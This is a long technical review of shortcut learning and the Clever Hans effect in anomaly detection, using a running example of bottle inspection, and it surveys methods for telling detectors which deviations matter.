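In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the supervised case by training a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

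At least three rules solve the training task: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. New pictures from the same distribution can't distinguish between these rules. Moving the shapes exposed the rule based on location, and randomizing their sizes would expose one that counts pixels. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the training data don't identify shape as the intended feature. They write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people usually have firm expectations. The network's architecture favoured location. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image.

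### When every label is the same

Location worked as a shortcut because it predicted the label. A one-class learner's training examples all have the same label, "normal", so no feature can correlate with it. The training data or the test set can still introduce shortcuts.

A detector can learn to use any feature that is constant across its normal training data as its rule for what counts as normal. Doorenbos and colleagues call these features invariants. In the example of bottles and a conveyor belt, they include daylight as well as an intact surface.

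*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) measured how much detectors depend on such constants by changing the lighting and camera position in test images. Detectors that compare a test image with normal ones lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points of AUROC, or 38.2% to 73.5% of their margin above chance. The paper's classifier trains on normal images and on synthetic anomalies, which an image editor produces from a short written description of each product. Its AUROC fell only from 94.9% to 94.1%, and it lost 0.7 points when trained without brightness and zoom changes. A person writes the descriptions and checks the results, so the classifier receives information about relevant attributes that is absent from the normal images. The evidence covers one benchmark and two artificial changes. On unchanged images, the classifier scored 1.5 to 2.8 points below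 the two best detectors.

The shortcut for a reconstruction detector is to copy every input, which *BoRAD* (Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) calls the identity shortcut. A layer that processes one pixel at a time copies an image perfectly if its weight matrix is the identity and its bias is zero. A detector that copies everything raises no alarms, unlike one that relies on brightness, which raises unwanted ones. Hoang and colleagues attribute the identity shortcut to training that "never explicitly defines what must be rejected". The risk grows when one network has to reconstruct many products, because it needs enough capacity to copy a wide range of images.

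A detector can also score well with the wrong rule if the test set's anomalies differ from normal data in some easy feature. Suppose a detector measures only darkness, and its test set has 100 intact bottles photographed in daylight and 100 cracked ones, 80 of them photographed at dusk. The detector scores every dusk image as more anomalous than every intact bottle and does no better than chance on the other 20 cracked bottles, so its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If all the cracked bottles had been photographed in daylight, its AUROC would have been 0.5.

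Ahmed and Courville found such coincidences in standard tests using their model of pixel values. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) used classifiers of water birds and land birds, trained on photographs whose backgrounds tended to match the type of bird. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the detectors accepted 37% of outliers without the training backgrounds but 74% of outliers with them. Testing only on outliers without those backgrounds would have made the detectors look much better at detecting that no known bird was present.

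A benchmark can also influence which methods researchers develop, even if no detector trains on its labels. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) attributes PatchCore's 99.6% on MVTec AD partly to patch features that suit texture defects, and warns that such methods can do worse on new kinds of object. To show when methods depend on their benchmark in this way, *Environment-biased Feature Ranking for Novelty Detection Robustness* (2023) built a benchmark with five levels of spurious correlation between content and style.

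### Right answers from the wrong pixels

In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect is a correct prediction based on the wrong features. It is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintentional changes in its handler's expression and posture. The review also gives the usual formal account of the effect, which concerns supervised models trained to predict a known target y = f(x).

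Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the effect in three detectors:

- a kernel density estimator on pixels;
- an autoencoder;
- a deep one-class model, which uses features from a pretrained network. The team tuned the scaling of these features with the help of some outliers.

They tested the detectors on MNIST-C, which contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, and on the 15 products in MVTec AD. For both datasets, they could get a mask marking the anomalous pixels in each image.

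To compare the basis of each anomaly score with the mask, the team divided the score among the pixels. The autoencoder's score is already a sum of squared errors, one per pixel. For the density estimator, a pixel's contribution depends on how it differs from the training images, with closer images counting more. For the deep model, the team passed the contributions back through the network layer by layer. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each resulting heat map and the mask, which is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. Their Clever Hans score is the AUROC minus this similarity, both in per cent.

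The table gives each detector's highest Clever Hans score on MVTec AD. The match with the mask follows by subtraction.

| Detector | Product | AUROC | Match with the mask | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

On the digits, the highest scores were lower, at 31.9, 43.2 and 59.7.

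Each detector went wrong in its own way. With many pixels, the distances from a test image to all the training images become nearly equal, so the nearest ones hardly count more than the rest. The density estimator's score is then roughly

‖x − x̄‖² + constant,

where x̄ is the average training image. This explains the reaction to wood grain that Ruff and colleagues also reported: the grain always differs from the average of many boards, and in one example it contributed far more to the score than the small holes that were the actual defect.

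The autoencoder responded to whatever it copied badly. In one image of a bottle seen from above, it copied a large contamination in the centre better than the fine detail near the edge, so most of the anomaly score came from the edge. The deep model's response depended on what its pretrained features emphasised. In an image of an open zipper, it responded mainly to the border between the fabric and the white background, and much less to the opening.

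A detector can have a high Clever Hans score even when its heat map highlights only pixels in the defect. Suppose the defect's mask covers 400 pixels and the heat map is spread evenly over 25 of them. The cosine similarity is then only 25/(5 × 20) = 0.25, so with an AUROC of 95%, the Clever Hans score would be 70. The wood, bottle and zipper examples are better evidence that a detector relies on irrelevant pixels, because their heat maps lie largely outside the defect.

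Kauffmann and colleagues also combined the three detectors by bagging. They standardised each detector's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, then averaged them. Across the MVTec products, the deep model had a higher AUROC than the combination but a stronger Clever Hans effect. The combination ranked first when both measures were considered together. Its heat maps covered a wider range of features and overlapped more often with the defects, though they still differed greatly from the defect masks.

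The team describes the average as a soft logical OR, since a high score from one detector can raise the total. *Lost in Permissions* (2026), which looks for Microsoft 365 apps with unusual permissions, instead keeps only apps that all three of its detectors flag. For each pair of these detectors, 74% to 84% of the apps flagged by at least one were flagged by both.

Both papers combine detectors to reduce the influence of any single one, but their combinations define an anomaly differently. Suppose one bottle detector responds to cracks, another to colour and a third to brightness. Combining them with OR flags every bottle that is cracked, brown or photographed at dusk, while AND flags only bottles that are all three. Neither rule flags all cracked bottles and nothing else.

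### A change in image resizing

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested what happens when a feature that a detector relies on disappears (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024, since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). Their main detector, D2Neighbors, scores an image by a soft minimum of its squared pixel distances to the training images. They kept the five MVTec products on which it worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

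The team divided the scores among pixels and also among spatial frequencies, which range from broad areas of light to fine grain. The defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. At high frequencies, the detector responded to wood stripes, specks on pills and individual toothbrush bristles, which usually do not indicate a defect.

The team then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs to 224 × 224 pixels. The original software kept individual pixels, which left the pictures grainy, while the new software smoothed them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught. For the last two columns, the team blurred every image before training and testing.

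| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing | Original, with blur | Smoother, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With squared differences, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the images had improved. PatchCore does not compare raw pixels, yet its score on toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing weakened the thin bent bristles so much that PatchCore's features no longer captured them.

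Cleaner images can cause a detector to miss defects. Suppose fine texture adds 10 points to every anomaly score, a defect adds another 4, and the threshold is 12. Defective products score 14 and trigger the alarm. If smoothing reduces the texture's share to 6, they score 10 and pass. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' institute, describes this kind of failure, in which less noise makes every product look normal. In the example, defective products still score 10 and intact ones 6, so a threshold of 8 would catch the defective products and pass the intact ones. F1 scores at a fixed threshold cannot separate the measured loss caused by such a shift in scores from the loss caused by worse ranking.

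The study identifies inductive bias as the main cause, more than flaws in the data. Supervised networks can learn to filter out frequencies that don't help predict the labels. A pixel-wise distance has no such filter, so it adds up small differences across the whole image. The comparison of exponents supports this explanation. The detector that used absolute differences lost the most, and absolute differences give many small deviations more weight, relative to large ones, than fourth powers do.

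Blurring the images corrects the bias by adding another one, the assumption that fine grain does not matter. That assumption worked well for these five products, and PatchCore improved even with the original resizing. But if an engineer wants the detector to flag noise from the camera's sensor, blurring removes much of the evidence.

### Missed targets and missing targets

We can call a detector right for the wrong reason only if we have a right reason in mind. The horse's handler wanted it to do arithmetic, and Geirhos and colleagues expected the network to use shape. In both studies of the Clever Hans effect in anomaly detection, the detectors were meant to respond to the defects that MVTec marked on its products, but they learned from normal images without those marks. A density estimator that responds to wood grain is wrong for someone looking for holes, but it might suit a furniture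 maker who wants boards with matching grain and who would take the same heat map as evidence that it works.

A detector may respond to deviations other than the ones someone has specified as important, or nobody may have specified which deviations matter. A user can find out which is the case by trying to name, before looking at any scores, two images that the detector should rank in a particular order. If the user can do this and the detector reverses the order, engineers can change its features or training and test it again. If the user has no view about the order, a heat map can't show that the detector is wrong, and someone first has to decide which deviations it should detect.

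Many real cases lie in between. A bottler, for example, may know that cracks matter but supply only photographs of intact bottles. If the detector is trained without any information about its purpose and then misses a crack, the bottler can still fairly say that it failed, because the engineers knew what it was for.

A detector can fail at its mathematical task even if no user has stated a purpose. A kernel density estimator estimates density badly if its score reduces to the distance from an average image. An autoencoder is supposed to reconstruct something that looks normal, but Kauffmann and colleagues found that its output for an unusual input can lie far from any normal image. Fixing these faults would still not specify what the user wants the detector to find.

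Another objection is that a detector's purpose is often obvious. People install inspection cameras to find defects, not changes in the software that resizes the images. This is a good reason to criticise a detector that fails after such a change. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) similarly observes that domain experts often draw the boundaries between normal data, noise and anomalies for their own application. But the photographs don't contain this purpose, even when it is obvious to the experts. It can also vary between users, since a technician responsible for the image pipeline would want to know that the resizing software had changed.

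Supervised models can also learn the wrong target, and in goal misgeneralization, a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal. But in both cases, labels or rewards specify at least part of the intended target.

### Comparing detectors by kind of deviation

Disagreement between detectors can reveal where a target is missing. A simple diagnostic has four steps:

1. Train several detectors with different methods or features on the same normal data.
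2. Set each threshold so that every detector accepts the same share of unseen normal inputs, such as 95%.
3. Alter normal inputs in one way at a time, for instance by adding a crack, a new colour or dim light, and record how often each detector flags each kind of change.
4. Ask the user about the kinds on which the detectors disagree.

After the second step, the detectors have equal false-alarm rates on normal data. If one flags cracks and another flags dim light, the difference comes from their methods and features, and a user has to choose between the detectors.

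The digit experiments of Kauffmann and colleagues already contain a comparison of this kind. They report AUROCs, which require no threshold:

| Change to the digits | Kernel density estimator | Autoencoder | Deep one-class model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 8.0% | 99.4% | 31.1% |
| Fog | 62.1% | 100.0% | 17.4% |
| Shifted position | 76.2% | 90.2% | 98.8% |

The autoencoder almost always ranks blurred digits as more anomalous than clean ones, while the density estimator almost always ranks them as less anomalous. Someone who wants to reject blurred digits would therefore choose the autoencoder, and someone who wants to read them would choose the density estimator.

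In the closest recent study, *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) compared nine detectors on company ledgers into which they had inserted five types of anomaly: extreme amounts, extreme payment periods, two types of never-used account, and unusual pairs of accounts. They gave each detector a review budget of 100 entries, the number an auditor reads from the top of its ranking.

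On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 entries, principal component analysis and two kinds of autoencoder each placed an average of 98 anomalies in their top 100. At least 95.8 of those 98 were of one type, an entry on an account never used before. A nearest-neighbour detector found about a third as many anomalies, but they were spread over several types.

To measure this spread, Gronewald and colleagues give each type an equal share of the budget, here 20 entries, and don't count hits beyond that share. A list with 95.8 hits of one type and 2.2 of all the others combined then scores about (20 + 2.2)/100 = 0.22. The nearest-neighbour detector scored at least 0.284. On three of the four company ledgers, the detector with the best score on this measure was not the one with the most hits.

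Detectors with the same fixed budget can accept different shares of the normal data, but on this ledger the difference is tiny. Even with 67 false alarms among some 276,000 normal entries, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted more than 99.9% of them. The detectors were not strictly one-class learners, because the ledgers they learned from contained the inserted anomalies.

Part of the pattern came from how the team encoded the accounts. Each entry names an account and a contra account, the one on the other side of the transaction. A never-used account and a never-used contra account are almost the same anomaly, a code that appears nowhere else in the ledger, but the encoding made the first much easier to detect. The team gave every account its own column, so a never-used account stood out because no learned pattern explained its column. They described contra accounts mainly by how often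 each one occurs, and never-used contra accounts went largely undetected.

On a public synthetic ledger with eight types of anomaly, the nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies in the first 1,000 entries. But it did not find an example of one rare type, payments matched to unrelated transactions, until entry 4,641. Two simple detectors that check each field for rare values had found all eight types by entry 1,386.

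Detectors can disagree just as much in biology. *A New Framework for Explainable Rare Cell Identification in Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data* (2026) compared three detectors on tonsil cells. One cell ranked first under an isolation forest, which scores points by how easily random splits separate them, but 300th and 2,013th under the other two. The paper concludes that the detectors capture biologically distinct anomalies. A measurement error that affects only one detector could also produce these ranks, so a biologist still has to examine the cell.

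Agreement is harder to interpret, because detectors may share a bias. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compared detectors that use signals from inside language models. Two detectors that scored the same internal activations by different rules had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation fell to 0.60 when one of them used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the output. A panel of detectors built on one pretrained network may therefore provide little more evidence than a single detector. Even detectors with nothing in common could all raise an alarm the bottler doesn't want, such as for the bottle at dusk.

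## Ways to tell the detector which deviations matter

Photographs of intact bottles don't show whether a detector should ignore changes in lighting, so a bottler who doesn't want an alarm at dusk has to specify that separately. The bottler can name lighting as something to ignore, supply examples or descriptions of the defects that matter, or change which photographs count as normal. A detector can also report several kinds of deviation separately, so that each user can choose among them.

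### Naming an attribute to ignore

*RED PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) gives the example of a system that looks for traffic violations. If all the taxi drivers in its training videos are women and all the bus drivers are men, it may flag a woman driving a bus lawfully. The operator can't list every form of bad driving, but can name gender as a nuisance attribute.

Their method, Red PANDA, requires a label for the nuisance attribute on every training image, but no labels for the relevant attributes. The nuisance labels can be cheap. A plant usually knows which camera took a picture, and CLIP sorted images of shoes into photographs and sketches with 99.97% accuracy. For a nuisance such as lighting, the method works as follows:

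1. Start with a network pretrained on ImageNet, which turns each image x into features f(x).
2. Divide the training images into groups by lighting. Within each group, train the network to give different images dissimilar features. This spreads each group evenly over the same sphere, so that the features of daylight and dusk images follow the same distribution. An ordinary contrastive loss also compares images from different groups, which would reward the network for separating daylight from dusk.
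3. Train the network to give altered copies of the same image similar features.
4. Train a second network to rebuild each image from f(x) and the lighting label. Since the label already supplies the lighting, f(x) does not have to contain it, but it does have to contain whatever else the second network needs.
5. Score a new image by the distance from its features to those of the nearest training image. This step needs no lighting label.

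Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that matching the distributions does not guarantee a bottle the same features in any light. Suppose a plant makes equal numbers of tall and short bottles. The first network could give one set of features to tall bottles in daylight and short bottles at dusk, and another set to the remaining bottles. The distributions would match, and the second network could still rebuild every image, because the features and the lighting label together reveal the height. The team says that in practice, a bottle's features often do stay the same when the light changes.

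### Testing with pseudo-anomalies

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues removed some combinations of attributes from the training data. In the bottle example, the training set might contain tall bottles in daylight and at dusk, but short bottles only in daylight. An intact short bottle at dusk is then a pseudo-anomaly. They call a test image familiar if its combination of attributes occurs in the training data.

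They report three AUROCs, each of which compares two groups of test images:

- The anomaly detection score compares true anomalies with all normal images, including pseudo-anomalies. The ideal is 1.
- The pseudo-anomaly score compares pseudo-anomalies with familiar images. The ideal is 0.5, because the detector should not distinguish between them.
- The relative abnormality score compares true anomalies with pseudo-anomalies. The ideal is 1.

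The next table compares Red PANDA with a nearest-neighbour detector on unadapted ImageNet features. In Cars3D and SmallNORB, the nuisance is the camera's direction, and the anomalies are car models or other objects absent from training. Edges2Shoes contains photographs and sketches of shoes. Its anomalies are slippers, and its pseudo-anomalies are photographs of sandals and sketches of boots.

| Dataset | Detector | Anomaly detection | Pseudo-anomaly (ideal 0.5) | Relative abnormality |
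|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | Unadapted features | 0.946 | 0.564 | 0.916 |
| Cars3D | Red PANDA | 0.985 | 0.506 | 0.980 |
| SmallNORB | Unadapted features | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.768 |
| SmallNORB | Red PANDA | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.943 |
| Edges2Shoes | Unadapted features | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.455 |
| Edges2Shoes | Red PANDA | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

On SmallNORB, Red PANDA removed most of the bias against unusual camera directions. On the shoes, it got much better at detecting slippers but treated pseudo-anomalies as more suspicious than the unadapted features did. (The paper's text describes pseudo-anomalies as scoring higher than slippers there, but a relative abnormality of 0.719 means that slippers usually scored higher.)

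A detector that gives every image the same anomaly score gets the ideal pseudo-anomaly score of 0.5, so a good one doesn't show that a detector can find real anomalies. On SmallNORB, CSI's pseudo-anomaly score of 0.556 was closer to the ideal than Red PANDA's, but its anomaly detection score was only 0.618.

Red PANDA needs training images with different values of the nuisance. It would not help with the original bottle photographs, which were all taken in daylight. If the bottler added enough dusk photographs of every type of bottle, an ordinary detector might learn to accept dusk without Red PANDA. The method is therefore most useful when the training images include both kinds of lighting but some combinations of bottle type and lighting are missing.

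The groups must also be similar in other respects. If every bottle photographed at dusk is brown and every bottle photographed in daylight is green, matching the two groups can remove colour along with lighting. Cohen and colleagues expect results to get significantly worse when the groups overlap little, and note that such methods do less well on uncurated images. A user can also choose the wrong attribute to ignore. If a recycler reuses a detector that a bottler trained to ignore colour, it may miss brown bottles.

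### When a nuisance predicts the class

Classifiers offer another way to correct for a nuisance, such as an image's background. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* found that detection gets worse as backgrounds and class labels become more strongly correlated in the training data. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest that the classifier relies on the background, so it may confidently classify a boat on water as a water bird.

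Their remedy gives each training image the weight

p(y) / p(y | z),

where y is the class label and z the nuisance. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of green and brown bottles, with 90% of the green ones on a white belt and 90% of the brown ones on a black belt. A green bottle on the white belt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and one on the black belt gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. In the weighted data, the belt no longer predicts the colour of the bottle. A can on the white belt is then less likely to pass as a green bottle just because of the belt.

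On photographs of water birds and land birds, reweighting raised the AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9%. Five methods designed to help classifiers generalise across environments reached only 81.1% to 82.9%.

For detectors that use a classifier's features, Zhang and Ranganath also penalise the information that the features and the label together carry about the nuisance. They compute this penalty on the reweighted data because the belt predicts the bottle's colour in the original data, so making the features independent of the belt there would also remove much of the information about colour. Red PANDA could lose information about colour in the same way when all the bottles at dusk are brown. Reweighting can't correct this for a one-class learner, because all its images have the label "normal" and every weight is therefore 1.

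The nuisance labels do not have to be exact. Zhang and Ranganath got similar results when they used the outer border of each image in place of a background label. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) develops this idea by corrupting the relevant content of an image and using what remains to represent the nuisance. The user then has to know what matters instead of what to ignore, and the paper concludes that "additional knowledge is always required" for this kind of robustness. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses unknown spurious correlations without nuisance labels. But these correlations link a nuisance to class labels, and a one-class learner has only one label.

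### Grouping images by where they came from

A user may be unable to name the nuisance but know which hospital, camera or factory each image came from. Researchers call such a source an environment. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, add a penalty to a detector's training loss that makes normal images from different environments have similar features:

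Σ MMD(p(Z | normal, e), p(Z | normal, e′)), summed over pairs of different environments e and e′.

Z stands for the features. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions by comparing their averages after a kernel maps them into another space.

The features also have to remain informative, which Carvalho and colleagues illustrate with three coordinates. We can think of these as the heights of a bottle's left and right shoulders, which are equal in a normal bottle, and the brightness of the image. If the features keep only the left height, changes in brightness don't affect the detector, but it misses lopsided bottles. If they keep both heights, the detector can find a lopsided bottle in any light. If they keep all three coordinates, it may also flag a change in brightness.

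The team added the penalty to six existing detectors. On tissue images from hospitals not used in training, it raised the AUROC for detecting tumours by 2% to 8%. In another test, water birds were normal and land birds were anomalies. Of the training photographs, 3,498 had land backgrounds and 184 had water backgrounds. The penalty raised the AUROC by 5% to 15%, and the detectors did nearly as well on water backgrounds as on land backgrounds. But if the penalty is too strong, the features become uninformative, and in the extreme case every image gets the same features.

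The penalty aligns only normal images, because the training data contains no anomalies. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that this is enough if being an anomaly does not affect the nuisance. A cracked bottle that leaks and darkens the belt would violate this condition. Environments can also differ in ways that matter. If one of three production lines makes thinner glass, grouping the photographs by line effectively tells the detector to ignore thickness.

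*Env-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) tests detectors on wildlife-camera pictures, with animal classes absent from training as the anomalies. Its contrastive method pulls each picture's features towards those of the most similar picture from another camera. These features gave an average AUROC of 71.7% across eight anomaly detectors, compared with 63.0% for features from ordinary supervised training. The same method reached 70.4% without environment labels, which identify the camera, so the labels added only 1.3 points. With a nearest-neighbour detector, the labels lowered AUROC from 78.9% to 77.0%. The most similar picture from another camera may also show a different animal, in which case training pulls the features of two species together.

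### Supplying a few anomalies

If the bottler has kept some cracked bottles, photographs of them can show the detector what to look for. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extend Deep SVDD to use such examples. Their method, Deep SAD, minimises

(1/(n + m)) [Σᵢ dᵢ² + η Σⱼ (dⱼ²)^(yⱼ)] + a weight penalty,

where d is an image's distance from the centre in feature space. The first sum covers n unlabelled images, which the method assumes are mostly normal. The second covers m labelled ones, with y = 1 for normal images and y = −1 for anomalies, and η sets how much the labelled images count. A labelled anomaly therefore contributes 1/d². At a squared distance of 0.01 it contributes 100, and at a squared distance of 4 only 0.25, so training pushes it away from the centre.

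In the tiny network from the discussion of Deep SVDD, training on intact green bottles left w₃, the weight on crack length, at zero, so a cracked green bottle landed exactly on the centre. Labelling a green bottle with a crack of length 1 as an anomaly gives it a loss of 1/w₃², which forces w₃ away from zero, and the network starts to flag cracks. It still flags brown bottles, because the label did nothing to reduce its sensitivity to colour.

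An ordinary classifier trained to tell cracked bottles from intact ones may do worse than Deep SAD on other anomalies. Classifiers typically assume that members of a class resemble one another, so this one might label a drinks can "intact" because it doesn't look like a cracked bottle. Deep SAD still keeps normal images close together, so it has a better chance of detecting the can.

The team trained the detectors with one class of images as normal and labelled examples from one other class as anomalies. At test time, all nine other classes counted as anomalies, so eight were new to the detectors. On CIFAR-10, Deep SAD did best of the methods compared. When labels were scarce, the supervised classifier did poorly on the new classes. Both methods improved as the labelled anomalies became more varied, and on simpler images the classifier eventually caught up with Deep SAD.

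Training with labelled anomalies is like outlier exposure, but with real examples of what the detector should find. It can mislead the detector in the same way. If the bottler's cracked bottles were all photographed at dusk, the network can push them away from the centre by responding to darkness and still ignore cracks.

### Describing defects in words

A user who has no examples of cracked bottles can describe the defect in words. In *WinCLIP*, Jeong, Zou and colleagues (2023) use CLIP to compare an image with descriptions of normal and anomalous objects. They point out that a hole in cloth is a defect in ordinary clothing but may be intended in distressed fashion, and that words can make this distinction.

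WinCLIP combines words for an object's condition, such as "flawless" or "damaged", with templates such as "a photo of a [bottle] for visual inspection". It averages CLIP's features for all the normal descriptions and for all the anomalous ones, then calculates which average the image matches better. On MVTec AD, with no training images from the dataset, each addition improved the result:

| Information used | AUROC |
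|---|---|
| The word "normal" only | 34.2% |
| "Normal" and "anomalous" | 74.0% |
| Several words for each condition | 89.8% |
| Several templates as well | 90.8% |
| Several crops of each image as well | 91.8% |

When given only the word "normal", the detector usually ranked defective products as more normal than intact ones. It needed some description of the anomalies, even one as vague as "anomalous". More specific words can help more. On one type of circuit board in VisA, adding defect-specific descriptions raised the AUROC from 51.2% to 56.5%, which is still poor.

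Some defects are hard to describe without a reference. A metal nut lying upside down looks wrong only when compared with one lying the right way up. Jeong and colleagues therefore also compare each image with a few normal photographs, which raised the average on MVTec AD to 93.1% with one photograph and 95.2% with four. PatchCore reached only 83.4% with one photograph but 99.6% with the full training set, so descriptions are most valuable when normal images are scarce.

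*APRIL-GAN* (2023), which won a competition for detecting anomalies without training images of the products, also requires descriptions of both normal and abnormal objects. Using the same model, the bottler could describe an abnormal object as a "cracked bottle" and the recycler could describe it as a "brown bottle". But "damaged bottle" might also match a bottle with a scuffed label that the bottler is happy to sell.

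Detectors from 2025 and 2026 accept longer instructions, such as Nakata and colleagues' prompts for logical rules, product descriptions for creating synthetic anomalies, and definitions of an anomaly supplied with surveillance video. All of these methods depend on what whoever writes the text remembers to include. If a prompt for bottles covers colour and cracks but not caps, the resulting description may not mention that a cap is missing, and a detector that uses only the description can't flag it.

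### When the specification changes

Users also change their minds. The bottler might decide that light scuffs are acceptable, or a new customer might reject bottles with tiny air bubbles.

Saito and colleagues used MVTec AD to test both making a defect acceptable and making an acceptable deviation a defect. For the first change, they retrained the detector as described earlier for broken wire grids, but only for small defects, which covered less than 1% of the image on average. For the second, they used generated images with artificial defects. They trained one detector with 20 of these images among its normal examples and another without them, then tested both on 20 more.

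Their measure, S-AUROC, uses only the images whose status changes. It compares the scores these images get from two detectors, one trained under each specification. If broken grids become acceptable, their scores should fall. An S-AUROC near 50% means retraining made almost no difference.

| Detector | S-AUROC, defect becomes acceptable | S-AUROC, acceptable feature becomes a defect |
|---|---|---|
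| PatchCore | 50.75% | 50.23% |
| Dinomaly | 84.70% | 81.88% |
| GLASS | 86.29% | 83.25% |
| GLASS with RePaste | 86.88% | 83.75% |

Saito and colleagues suggest that PatchCore hardly adapts because it discards rare features when it compresses its collection of normal patches. If it drops the patches with scuffs, scuffed bottles keep triggering alarms even after the bottler adds images of them to the training set.

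GLASS trains on artificial anomalies. Its ordinary AUROC, which covers all test images, was 99.54% under the original specification but 94.65% after a defect became acceptable. A nearly perfect score under one definition of normal therefore doesn't ensure that retraining will work as well under another.

RePaste, the team's addition to GLASS, finds regions of a training image that score above 0.9 and blends them into the next training image. Rare but acceptable features, such as dust, then appear more often, and the detector learns to accept them. The gain was only about half a percentage point in each direction. Pasting the regions without blending raised the first S-AUROC to 87.48% but lowered the second to 78.26%. RePaste also needs a clean training set, since it would copy an unnoticed crack as readily as acceptable dust.

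The results for acceptable features that become defects are harder to interpret because the test images were generated. On carpets, GLASS and RePaste tended to flag the whole image, perhaps because its texture differed from that of a real photograph.

Removing images from the training set is also a weaker instruction than adding them. If the bottler deletes every photograph of a bottle with bubbles, the training set no longer shows that bubbles are acceptable, but it does not show that they are defects either. Whether the detector flags bubbles again depends on its features.

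### Reporting the kind of deviation

A detector could also report what kind of deviation it has found and let users decide which kinds matter. A single anomaly score is not enough for this. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends a theorem by Zhang and colleagues to show that two different kinds of anomaly can produce the same distribution of scores.

The paper's method, DISC, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and compares the result with the noisy version. It repeats this at several noise levels and records differences in pixel values, local structure, perceived similarity, texture and spatial frequency. These measurements form a long list of numbers instead of one score.

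The researchers then trained a small classifier on labelled examples to name the kind of shift. With ImageNet as normal data, it was right 62% of the time using DISC's measurements and 34% using the combined scores of ten older detectors. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the figures were almost equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%. When an algorithm grouped the ImageNet measurements without labels, its groups matched the true kinds 48% of the time, even though it was told how many kinds there were.

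The next table gives invented scores for the five bottle images on three separate measurements.

| Image | Colour | Brightness | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks can | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Cracked green bottle | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Brown bottle | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Green bottle at dusk | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Green bottle with sensor noise | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A recycler can set an alarm for colour above 5, which catches the can and the brown bottle. A lighting technician can use brightness above 5, which catches only the bottle at dusk. Both can use the same detector without retraining it. But an inspector who wants only cracks can't separate the cracked bottle from the noisy image, because none of the measurements distinguishes them. A measurement of whether a change follows a line or covers the whole image might separate them. Someone still has to choose the measurements, and a classifier trained to name known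 kinds of shift will label a new kind as one of those.

### Does guidance defeat the purpose?

One objection to all this guidance is that people use anomaly detection to find problems they did not foresee. If a user can describe the problem in advance, an ordinary classifier might be enough, and a detector that looks only for listed defects will miss any others.

This objection applies most clearly to lists of specific defects. A detector that compares photographs with the descriptions "flawless bottle" and "cracked bottle" may miss a wasp in the neck. Deep SAD is less vulnerable because it scores anomalies by their distance from the normal data, even when they resemble none of the labelled examples.

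Cohen and colleagues' main argument for naming nuisances is that it restricts the search less. They argue that people often know what to exclude, for legal or moral reasons or from experience, even when they can't foresee the anomalies. The bottler can name lighting and camera angle without having thought of wasps, and the detector can still flag anything else.

This reply is persuasive, but few engineers would have listed the image-resizing software as a nuisance before Kauffmann and colleagues found that changing it made detectors miss defects. A nuisance can also be the first sign of an unforeseen problem. If a motor beside the conveyor belt overheats and smoke dims the picture, a detector trained to ignore brightness may raise no alarm.

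Even without guidance, a detector's features favour some deviations over others. But those features may suit the task better than a user's guess, and Reiss and colleagues found that guidance toward the wrong attribute could be much worse than none. The bottler can reduce both risks by using a guided detector to stop the belt and an unguided one to select a few images for a person to review each day. The reviewer would dismiss most of the images of bottles at dusk but might notice the smoke.

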